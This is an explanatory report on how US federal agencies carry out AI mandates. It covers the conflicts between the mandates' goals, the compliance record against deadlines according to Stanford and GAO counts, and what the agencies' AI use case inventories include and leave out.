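# How US federal agencies carry out AI mandates with conflicting goals

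## What do federal AI mandates require, and where do their goals conflict?

Since 2019, US presidents and Congress have repeatedly instructed federal agencies on how to use artificial intelligence (AI). The instructions cover large departments, such as Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, and most smaller executive branch agencies. They direct agencies to adopt AI quickly while also testing it before relying on it, protecting people's privacy and civil rights, and telling the public what AI they use. Most of the detail comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tracks how they carry out the instructions.

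### Statutes, orders and memoranda

The two statutes that matter most for agencies' own use of AI are the AI in Government Act of December 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. Like any statute, each lasts until Congress repeals it or it reaches its own end date. Both appear as notes in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, and both work mainly through OMB. The 2020 Act requires OMB's director to send every agency head a memorandum on AI and to update it every two years for a decade. Each agency head then has 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to. The 2022 Act requires the director to make agencies keep a public inventory of their current and planned AI use cases.

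An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive agencies, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's EO 14110 of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An order can also cover less than a statute. President Trump's EO 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), set principles only for uses outside defense and national security. It also excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress partly shielded from presidential control.

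OMB memoranda turn statutes and executive orders into duties with deadlines. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, called such documents "intermediate instruments" that convert broad principles into structures and procedures. The main one now is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known by its number, M-25-21. Because it rests on the two statutes, it applies to the independent commissions. Some duties, such as publishing an AI strategy, apply only to the 24 largest agencies, known as the CFO Act agencies. The intelligence agencies are exempt from its safeguards, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses of AI.

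M-25-21 also does not cover national security systems, the computer systems that federal law sets apart for military, intelligence and similar work, which fall under separate policy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that President Trump told these agencies in June 2026 to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies.

The statutes limit what a new administration can undo. After President Trump rescinded EO 14110, the law still required OMB to issue a memorandum on AI, so OMB had to replace the 2024 one rather than cancel it. The replacement, M-25-21, is due for an update by April 3, 2027. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, has no replacement for M-25-21.

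| Date | Instrument | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | EO 13859 | Promote AI research, investment and coordination |
| December 2020 | EO 13960 | Set common principles for trustworthy AI in civilian agencies |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Remove barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and security |
| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Encourage adoption in line with privacy and civil rights; require public inventories |
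| October 2023 | EO 14110 | Coordinate safe and responsible AI across government (President Trump rescinded it in January 2025) |
| March 2024 | M-24-10 | Advance AI governance and innovation while managing risk (M-25-21 replaced it) |
| September 2024 | M-24-18 | Improve agencies' capacity to buy AI responsibly (M-25-22 replaced it) |
| January 2025 | EO 14179 | Remove barriers to American leadership in AI; order a new action plan and revised memoranda |
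| April 2025 | M-25-21 | Speed up adoption; keep safeguards for high-impact AI |
| April 2025 | M-25-22 | Make the purchase of AI efficient and responsible |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommend policy actions to agencies |
| July 2025 | EO 14319 | Buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral |
| December 2025 | M-26-04 | Write the principles of EO 14319 into contracts (expires December 2027 unless OMB extends it) |

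GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda and counted 94 government-wide requirements that still had work due as of July 2025. Of these, 15 belong to OMB, 10 to the Commerce Department and its advisory committee, 18 to four other named bodies, and the remaining 51 to agencies at large. The total measures only volume, so OMB's duty to supply a template for compliance plans counts as much as its duty to make every agency keep an inventory. One of the 94 directs a committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists.

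GAO also found ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch, including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National AI Advisory Committee. Their listed duties are to advise, coordinate, convene and report, and none has the power to make an agency switch off a system.

### Who checks, and what follows from a failure

That leaves OMB with the most direct hold on agencies. They send it their compliance plans and inventories and must report to it within 30 days of granting a waiver, a written decision to excuse one system from one or more safeguards. It is much less clear what OMB would do about an agency that fell short. While OMB was drafting M-24-10, some commenters asked it to tie agency budgets to compliance. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had several ways of overseeing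 agencies and saw no need to commit to those consequences in advance.

The only firm consequence in M-25-21 is that an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI that lacks the required safeguards. (High-impact AI is, roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people.) The memorandum sets no firm penalty for the agency itself, which also decides whether its own system has failed. OMB stated that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit could not sue under it. They would need to rely on another law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process, which still applies in full.

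GAO can audit agencies and recommend changes, but it cannot compel them to act. Of the 35 recommendations it made on AI requirements in December 2023, agencies had carried out four by July 2025. OMB officials declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 review and did not respond to the draft.

GAO depends on agencies to cooperate with its audits. In September 2026, it reported on how agencies had protected data that they opened to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Four gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage (FedScoop, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). That audit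 was not about AI mandates, and agencies may be more open about AI than about DOGE, but GAO needs records for any audit. GAO plans to do more work on AI, and its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring government AI use and hiring AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

The written mandates give a smaller role to inspectors general, the independent auditors inside each agency. One commenter on the 2023 draft of M-24-10 asked OMB to explain what the memorandum meant for them. OMB pointed to a general provision that all officials keep their existing authorities, and it kept that provision in M-25-21. In the 2022 Act, Congress asked only the Homeland Security inspector general to identify what training the office would need to keep up with AI.

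The 2022 Act requires OMB to brief Congress on AI contracts until December 2027. Congress can also request audits, change the law or withhold money. A Senate committee report prompted GAO's review of the Pentagon, published in October 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*. In the review, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Defense Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations, which is about the strongest step auditors can take.

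### When goals conflict

A goal conflict arises when doing more of one required thing leaves an agency able to do less of another, and no rule ranks the two. An agency that spends its software budget on a translation tool and so cannot buy a chatbot faces an ordinary trade-off, because nobody ordered it to buy both. If the drafters said which duty gives way, the agency has no goal conflict either.

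Drafters of AI mandates often join two goals with the word "while" without specifying which should take priority. Congress asked in 2020 for ways to remove barriers to AI "while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security". OMB similarly described M-24-10 as striking a balance between the benefits of AI and its risks. This language doesn't help an official decide what to do when a system is otherwise ready to launch but its testing is unfinished.

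### Speed against testing

M-25-21 emphasizes speed, requiring agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach", remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements and put AI into use promptly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described this as a fundamental shift from the previous administration. In a companion White House release (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

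The same memorandum sets minimum risk management practices for high-impact AI, which take time to carry out. Before deployment, the agency must test the system against expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer within the agency who did not help build the system must examine the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight, appeals and a channel for public feedback.

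Here OMB does appear to rank the goals, putting testing ahead of speed. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that lacks them.

An agency can avoid the rule that puts testing first in three ways, though. It can decide that a use is not high-impact. It can run the system as a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Or that officer can grant a waiver, on a written finding that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB also charged the chief AI officer with championing AI adoption in the agency. The rule therefore binds only after someone with a stake in speed has agreed that it applies, though this does not mean that officers approve systems without scrutiny.

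In federal hiring, for example, M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Both positions are compatible with M-25-21, because the classification depends on how much weight the AI's output carries in practice.

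The Biden administration faced the same conflict and made concessions to both sides. Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 wanted agencies to wait to remove barriers until other safeguards were ready. OMB refused because promoting innovation was one of the memorandum's core objectives. It also refused to ban particular uses, such as emotion recognition or predictive policing, and relied instead on a general rule against using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. It gave agencies four more months, until December 1, 2024, to put the safeguards in place. The new administration changed the emphasis considerably in 2025, but the Biden policy already combined a push for adoption with a stop-use rule.

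### Discrimination and "ideological neutrality"

Congress told OMB in 2020 to identify best practices for finding and reducing "any discriminatory impact or bias" against groups that federal law protects. M-24-10 added equity language and controls on disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. M-25-21 kept a narrower version, which requires agencies to plan for "unlawful discrimination" when they assess high-impact systems and, where relevant, to describe what the data contain about protected classes.

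In July 2025, EO 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", added two requirements for federal agencies buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models must be truthful, and they must be ideologically neutral, which means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turned these principles into contract terms and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

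The two duties can conflict when an accurate tool produces unequal outcomes. Suppose an agency buys an LLM to summarize loan applications, and testing shows that the summaries are harsher on equally qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Those summaries are inaccurate, so truthfulness and anti-discrimination law both call for a fix. Now suppose instead that each summary is accurate by the agency's own measure, but the tool still leads to many more refusals for that group. An official worried about discriminatory impact would want the vendor to adjust the model, while an official enforcing neutrality could see that adjustment as the kind of built-in judgment that the contract forbids.

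OMB gave no test for telling these apart. It told agencies to follow M-26-04 alongside M-25-21 without saying which prevails. Civil rights statutes outrank both documents, which settles the clear cases of unlawful discrimination but not the contested ones. The penalties also conflict, since a vendor that refuses to correct a neutrality violation can lose its contract.

I would not make the overlap larger than it is.

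The neutrality duty covers LLMs that agencies buy. Many high-impact uses, such as matching faces or controlling industrial robots, usually involve other kinds of AI. OMB lets each agency decide whether the duty applies to those other kinds of AI and to models the agency builds itself.

Agencies also decide how closely to examine a vendor's model. They must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs, but asking for bias test results is optional. Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* in March that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts, which agencies need amend only "to the extent practicable" before extending them. If that is right, the neutrality duty may conflict with anti-discrimination work less often than its wording suggests, because few agencies will check closely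 for either neutrality or discrimination.

### Disclosure against secrecy and security

Congress ordered agencies to post their compliance plans and gave no general exception, but agencies have more room to withhold inventories and strategies. When commenters on the 2023 draft of M-24-10 warned that publishing these documents could help attackers, OMB answered in March 2024 that the statute left it no choice about the plans. For inventories and strategies, it pointed to the existing rules on withholding sensitive documents.

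Congress wrote the inventory requirement more loosely. Agencies must publish their inventories "to the extent practicable" and in line with laws that protect privacy, law enforcement and national security information. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites this Act, EO 13960 and M-25-21 as the basis for yearly reporting.

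The rules on sharing computer code follow the same pattern. Under M-25-21, agencies must share their custom-built AI code with the rest of government and release it publicly where practicable. They may withhold it if a law or contract forbids release, or if sharing would create an "identifiable risk" to national security, privacy, safety, or the agency's own mission, programs or operations. This last exception could cover many cases.

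The drafters ranked secrecy above publication where another law requires secrecy. The goals conflict where no secrecy law applies and an official decides alone whether publication is practicable or a risk is identifiable. The public cannot easily check that judgment, because the evidence for it is the material the agency withheld.

Record-keeping rules also limit what outsiders can learn about how agencies use AI. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An exchange with a chatbot may become one if officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it, but even then it may be a "transitory" record that the agency can destroy once it no longer needs it. An agency may therefore have lawfully kept no record of how much an AI system shaped a decision.

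### Human oversight against staff cuts

Agencies need staff to carry out most of the safeguards in M-25-21, including people to run tests, review impact assessments for systems they did not work on, watch for faults, train operators and hear appeals. Governance boards at the largest agencies must include staff who handle privacy, civil rights and legal advice. OMB set no minimum number of staff for any of this. It told agencies to use existing bodies and processes where they can, and it let them give the chief AI officer's job to someone who already holds another post.

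Meanwhile, the president ordered agency heads in February 2025 (EO 14210) to prepare large-scale layoffs and, with some exceptions, to hire no more than one person for every four who left. An agency that complies by cutting the office that would hear appeals, or the analysts who could act as independent reviewers, makes the AI requirements harder to meet. Less than two months later, OMB strongly encouraged agencies to recruit AI talent (M-25-21), but it did not explain how that fits with the hiring limit.

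The conflict is between the two documents, so a reader of either one alone would miss it. EO 14110 had at least supported both hiring and oversight through a government-wide drive to recruit AI specialists, until President Trump rescinded it. Under M-24-10, people affected by some AI-enabled decisions could also opt out, where practicable, and deal with a person, which required more of human staff. M-25-21's list of safeguards omits that general opt-out, although pilot programs should still offer a choice when possible.

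OMB softened the remaining duties with phrases such as "when practicable" and "when appropriate". Some of this flexibility is sensible. For example, OMB notes that a safety mechanism that must act within a second cannot wait for a person to approve it. But the same phrases could let an agency with too few reviewers conclude that review is not practicable and that it therefore needs fewer reviewers.

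The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to a GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In January, the department had issued a strategy that prioritized speed in developing AI. This does not prove that staff cuts caused the vacancies, and M-25-21 does not cover much of the department's AI. GAO recommended that the department's chief AI office act on its workforce needs and settle who does what in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve responsible-AI problems.

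## Have agencies met the deadlines?

Before 2023, agencies missed most of the AI deadlines that outsiders could check. In 2024 the largest agencies met most of theirs, while smaller ones did much worse. For a large share of the duties, including many with deadlines, nobody outside government can tell whether agencies carried them out.

### The count in late 2022

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) was the first systematic check of the early mandates. The three Stanford researchers listed every requirement that EO 13859, EO 13960 and the AI in Government Act placed on a federal body, then searched in October and November 2022 for public evidence that each had been met. They excluded one requirement because its deadline had not yet passed, leaving 45.

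Some of the 45 requirements had a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. Others called for a product with no deadline, or for continuing effort, such as taking part in interagency bodies. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented if public evidence showed the work was done, even if it was late. They marked it as not implemented if a product with a deadline had not appeared, or if the evidence strongly suggested failure. If public evidence was missing or unclear, they marked it as unknown.

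Those last two rules overlap, because a product that never appears also leaves no record. In doubtful cases the researchers assumed that agencies had acted in good faith, so they probably classified some failures as unknown.

| Instrument | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| EO 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
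| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and they contradict its main summary table. That table swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented", so it shows 16 percent implemented and 27 percent not. The swap distorts the AI in Government Act most, making it appear 67 percent implemented when the true figure is 17 percent. The text beside the table also gives 11 of 45 requirements as "roughly 27 percent", but 11 of 45 is 24 percent. The appendix, which lists the requirements by section number, has 12, or about 27 percent.

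The 27 percent implementation rate overstates how often agencies met their deadlines, because it counts late work as implemented. Seven of the 12 implemented requirements had deadlines, and agencies missed at least three of them. OMB was about two months late in asking the public how to improve access to federal data for AI. A White House committee delivered a report on cloud computing for AI research about 16 months late. OMB's M-21-06, a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI outside government, was due around August 2019 and came out in November 2020, about 15 months late, though Lawrence and colleagues put the delay at about 16. They marked another seven requirements with deadlines as not implemented, so agencies missed at least ten of the 14 deadlines whose outcome was known.

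Agencies did worse on Congress's deadlines than on the White House's. The AI in Government Act set four tasks with deadlines, and by late 2022 agencies had completed none of them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had to give Congress a plan for an AI occupational series, the civil service's classification for a type of job, by May 2021. It then had to create the series and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed by July 2022. OMB had to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies had to publish their plans for following it by April 2022. GAO later pointed out that agencies could not write those plans until OMB had written the memorandum, so one late document accounts for two of the four failures.

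### Five plans from 41 agencies

OMB eventually issued M-21-06, which required each agency with authority to regulate AI to write a plan. The plan had to report which statutes gave the agency that authority, what information on AI it collected from the companies it regulated, which rules hindered AI, and what the agency planned to do. OMB supplied a template, set a deadline of May 17, 2021, and told agencies where on their websites to post the plans.

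Eighteen months after that date, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from five of 41 agencies. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes, 32 sets of information it was collecting, 12 priority uses of AI, ten barriers and four planned actions. The other three plans, from Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Agency for International Development, did not identify any statute that gave the agency authority over AI. The Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and vehicle safety, had not posted a plan.

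The agencies had a partial excuse, because nobody had told them whether they were covered. EO 13859 left that decision to the co-chairs of a White House committee, who did not publish a list. The researchers asked a committee member which agencies it included and got no answer, so they built their own list from cabinet-level bodies, independent regulators and the development agency. Some of the 36 agencies that posted nothing may not have owed a plan, so the true compliance rate could be higher than 12 percent.

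### What the public record misses

Outsiders can count only what agencies publish, and agencies may do more than that. A department that reviewed its AI research budget under EO 13859 had no general duty to announce the review. For this reason, Lawrence and colleagues warn that their method may understate implementation.

A duty marked as unknown can also turn out to have been unmet. EO 13960 required OPM to list the government's rotational programs, which let staff work temporarily in another agency, and to report on how these could spread AI expertise. The Stanford researchers marked both duties as unknown in November 2022. According to GAO, OPM later told auditors that it had created the list after asking agencies for data in June 2023. OPM had therefore not yet done the work in November 2022, although both duties had a deadline.

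### GAO's 35 recommendations

GAO's December 2023 audit is a useful check because auditors can ask for documents that agencies never post. It covered 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, all but the Defense Department. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. That looks better than the Stanford result, but GAO did its audit a year later and looked only at large agencies and selected requirements.

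The audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were to complete or correct AI use case inventories. Ten were to develop a plan to bring each AI application into line with EO 13960 or retire it. Four were for departments to produce the regulatory plans that had been due in May 2021. The other six went to OMB, OPM and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and concerned government-wide duties.

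By August 2024, GAO had closed four of its 35 recommendations as implemented. One was for the Department of Transportation, which sent OMB its regulatory plan in April 2024, almost three years late. Two more were for OPM, which published its list of rotational programs and advice on using them.

The fourth was a public roadmap of future AI guidance, which EO 13960 had required OMB to publish. OMB argued that EO 14110 had superseded the roadmap by listing OMB's tasks and their dates. GAO agreed and closed the recommendation in July 2024. President Trump rescinded EO 14110 six months later.

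GAO had recorded no further completions by July 2025, about a year later, including among the 15 on inventories and the ten on bringing applications into compliance. Eight agencies had told GAO they expected to finish some of this work between September 2024 and the end of January 2025, but GAO credited none of them with doing so.

An agency may have acted on a recommendation that is still open. EPA reported in June 2024 that it had updated its inventory and adopted a governance plan, but it did not give the auditors the documents. Some of this work may also have seemed pointless after the change of administration, since much of it referred to policy under review. That excuse is weaker for the inventories, which Congress had required by law in 2022.

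In the same audit, GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them M-21-06 covered, but the office disagreed. As of July 2024, more than five years after President Trump signed EO 13859, the office had sent GAO no update, and agencies still had no official list of those covered.

### EO 14110: claims and checks

Agencies carried out President Biden's EO 14110 much more visibly. At the end of January 2024, three months after he signed it, the White House listed nearly 30 completed tasks and reported that agencies had finished every action due within 90 days, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Fewer than 20 of the listed tasks had come due, because seven had no specific deadline and agencies had finished three early.

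Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) described the progress as swift and the openness as greater than for earlier AI orders, but it could not confirm everything. Its public tracker counted a requirement as implemented only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet. Requirements without conclusive evidence were marked "not verifiably implemented", though the agency may still have done the work. The tracker used "in progress" for work that was partial, ambiguous or continuing.

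The White House later asserted that agencies had missed no deadlines. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) repeat this claim in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, but they cite a fact sheet from the day Biden signed the order, which could not have shown whether agencies met their deadlines. They add that public efforts to verify implementation independently had run into more difficulty.

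GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) is the best independent evidence. It examined 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them by June, a far better result than any from 2022. But GAO chose these requirements because they set clear expectations, and they concerned management and hiring, which are largely within the government's own control. They make up about a tenth of the order's tasks, which number nearly 150 by MeriTalk's count. Some of the work may also have been a few weeks late, since GAO reported only that it was complete by June.

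No one can now complete the record for EO 14110, because any deadline after January 2025 lapsed with the order.

### Compliance plans in 2024

In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, the memorandum Congress had wanted by October 2021, about two years and five months late. This was five months after EO 14110, which had also told OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI. The White House had already announced in May 2023 that a draft was coming, so the order was not the only push. Even so, OMB moved far faster after the order than it had under the statute alone.

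M-24-10 required every agency to designate a chief AI officer within 60 days, by May 27, 2024. Within 180 days, each agency also had to publish either the compliance plan that the 2020 Act requires or a statement that it used no AI covered by the memorandum. Wang and colleagues searched the public record up to October 20, 2024, for evidence that agencies had done both. They give the second deadline as September 24 in some places and September 27 in others, but 180 days from the memorandum's release on March 28 is September 24.

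All 24 CFO Act agencies named a chief AI officer on time, usually by adding the role to an existing official's job. Nineteen of the 24 posted their compliance plans by the deadline, and the other five did so within several weeks. Of 11 other agencies reviewed, each with at least 1,000 employees, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the National Archives, only three posted a plan or statement on time. Three more followed within weeks, and five had posted nothing by October 20.

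Across the government, 42 agencies published plans and 13 published statements that they did not use covered AI. Counting each department and its bureaus as one agency, these 55 made up 64 percent of the 86 agencies. Excluding the 35 larger agencies, about half of the rest responded (25 of 51).

Some of the missing agencies may have complied without a public record. Wang and colleagues found named chief AI officers for only 80 of 266 agencies and bureaus, but they suspect the real number is much higher, because an agency could notify OMB without posting the name. Compliance plans, however, had to be published, so an agency that only sent its plan to OMB did not meet the requirement.

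The study compares its 86 percent rate for large agencies (30 of 35) with the 12 percent of agencies (5 of 41) that had published regulatory plans under EO 13859. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier group included many small commissions. All five plans came from the group's 19 CFO Act agencies, so the fairer comparison for the largest agencies is 5 of 19 in 2022 with 24 of 24 in 2024. The change is still very large, even though the earlier agencies had had 18 months after their deadline to catch up and the later ones less than four weeks.

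Many of the plans also gave little detail on how agencies would carry them out. Wang and colleagues scored the 42 plans against 58 questions drawn from OMB's instructions. Thirty-two plans described what the agency's AI governance body was supposed to achieve, but only 14 explained how it would do so. Twenty-five agencies reported that they had written rules for generative AI, and nine described how the safeguards worked. OMB did not require agencies to answer every question, so a gap in a plan was not a breach. Still, these gaps seem more important than a plan being several weeks late. The researchers, who also interviewed chief AI officers, warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the letter of a rule but neglect its purpose.

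### The deadlines of 2025

M-24-10 also required CFO Act agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI by March 28, 2025. M-25-21 replaced that memo on April 3, six days after the strategies were due, and set a new deadline of September 30, 2025.

The next round of compliance plans was due at the same time, 180 days after the new memorandum. Agencies also had to start following OMB's new rules on AI contracts then. The largest agencies therefore had three AI deadlines at the end of September 2025, and the safeguards for high-impact AI were due in April 2026.

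Neither of the main counts covers the September deadline. Wang and colleagues stopped counting in October 2024, and GAO published its list of current requirements on September 9, 2025, three weeks before the deadline. Agencies had to post both their strategies and their compliance plans, so anyone could repeat the Stanford count by checking agency websites. A new count would also need to record when each document appeared, because the 2022 study scored a report that was 16 months late the same as one that was on time.

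According to GAO, OMB had until November 20, 2025 to issue purchasing guidance implementing EO 14319. It issued that guidance, M-26-04, in December. OMB had again missed a deadline set specifically for it, though by only a few weeks, compared with 15 months for M-21-06 and two years and five months for M-24-10.

### Which features went with compliance?

Drafters can set a deadline for a duty, name the body responsible, supply a template or require the result to be public. If these features work, agencies should have a better record on the duties that include them.

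Agencies completed requirements with deadlines about as often as those without. In Lawrence and colleagues' data, agencies had verifiably implemented 7 of 26 dated requirements (27 percent) and 5 of 19 undated ones (26 percent). The paper reports that dated requirements did better under the two executive orders (7 of 22 against 4 of 17). That advantage disappears in the overall figures because agencies had verifiably implemented none of the four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act.

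All seven requirements that the researchers marked as not implemented had a deadline. This partly follows from their coding rules, but deadlines also make failure easier to identify, because an agency told only to "pursue" a goal has no date by which it has clearly failed.

Agencies have a better record when a mandate names the body responsible. The 13 requirements that GAO found agencies had met under EO 14110 were specific tasks. In the December 2023 audit, GAO found that the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration had each carried out the government-wide AI task it checked. Commerce had written a plan for AI technical standards, and the General Services Administration had set up a center to help other agencies adopt AI. The pattern also appears outside AI. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the three agencies responsible for the 55 leadership and oversight requirements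 in a 2021 executive order had completed 49 of them.

The AI in Government Act also set deadlines for OMB and OPM, and both missed them. As of May 2024, OPM had estimated the number of AI jobs but had not created or updated an occupational series for them. OMB is responsible for pressing other agencies to meet their deadlines, so when OMB itself is late, only Congress and the rest of the White House can press it.

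Templates and posting duties are harder to credit. Agencies at large have had three comparable publishing duties, and each came with a date, a template and an instruction to post the result online:

| Duty | Due | When researchers checked | All agencies in scope | CFO Act agencies in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory plans under M-21-06 | May 2021 | November 2022 | 5 of 41 | 5 of 19 |
| First AI use case inventories under EO 13960 | March 2022 | November 2022 | 17 of 78 | 17 of 22 |
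| Compliance plans under M-24-10 | September 2024 | October 2024 | 55 of 86 | 24 of 24 |

All three had the same features, so those features cannot explain why the share of agencies that published rose from 12 percent to 64 percent. A template may still affect what agencies write. Wang and colleagues reconstructed OMB's template from instructions that appeared word for word in 11 of the 2024 plans.

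A drafting change in M-24-10 may have helped. In 2022 an agency with no inventory might have had no AI or might have ignored the order, and neither EO 13960 nor its guidance required it to say which. Lawrence and colleagues recommended that future mandates specify how to interpret a missing inventory. M-24-10 required agencies without covered AI to say so in writing, which 13 did, and treated silence as non-compliance.

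By 2024 the public was also paying far more attention to AI, OMB had appointed an AI director, and the White House was posting agencies' plans on a central website. Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which of these changes mattered. Outside scrutiny may also have had some effect. After the Stanford team released its first findings in December 2022, at least eight CFO Act agencies posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one, although some may have been about to do so anyway.

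A change of president may also explain why agencies met some deadlines and missed others. Agencies' deadlines under the two Trump orders fell after President Biden took office, while the deadlines they met in 2024 came from the sitting president's own order. However, a change of president does not explain every delay, because OMB issued M-21-06 fifteen months late while President Trump, who had ordered it, was still in office.

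Compliance was linked more consistently to an agency's size than to anything in how the mandates were drafted. In 2024, all of the CFO Act agencies published a plan, compared with about half of the others. The gap was wider for the first inventories. Of the 22 CFO Act agencies that owed one, 17 had posted an inventory or declared that they had nothing to list, while none of the other 56 agencies had done either.

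## What do the AI use case inventories show, and what do they leave out?

Agencies' AI use case inventories are the main public record of the civilian government's use of AI. They show which agencies report the most AI and roughly what it is for. They are weaker evidence of growth, because OMB has changed what agencies must list between editions. They contain almost nothing on how well the systems work, because OMB does not ask agencies to report it.

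### What agencies must list

OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Each entry describes a purpose, so one product can appear in many entries. In 2025 agencies listed 102 uses that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

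For the 2025 edition, agencies filled in up to 23 fields for each use, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it and whether it handles personal information. They filled in nine more for each deployed system they classed as high-impact, covering safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies sent their entries to OMB by December 22, 2025, and had until January 28, 2026 to post the releasable ones on their own websites. OMB then merged the agencies' files into one and published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

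The inventories include AI that agencies are still developing or buying, as well as pilots and systems in full use. A retired use stays listed for one more edition. An agency that is unsure whether to list a use should include it, unless an exemption applies.

The inventories leave out a lot of AI because the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. GAO, working with Defense officials, used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose contracts to examine for *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026). That list has no public counterpart.

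Basic and applied research is also mostly exempt, but OMB has narrowed the exemption. In 2024 agencies had to list a research use only if it was influencing decisions about individuals or had an approved path into operations, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. For 2025 OMB also required them to list research meant to produce a particular application for the agency's own use. That change probably affected the totals more than any other.

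OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively. These include drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code, transcribing meetings and unlocking phones by face recognition. An agency certifies to OMB that it has such uses and posts a list of them, but it does not describe each one. Any use it considers high-impact still needs its own entry. According to the Energy Department's inventory page, its list gives estimated license counts for each category.

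As a result, some of the most widely used AI in government adds little to the totals. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Such a chatbot may be one line on the collective list, while a research prototype with few users can have a full entry.

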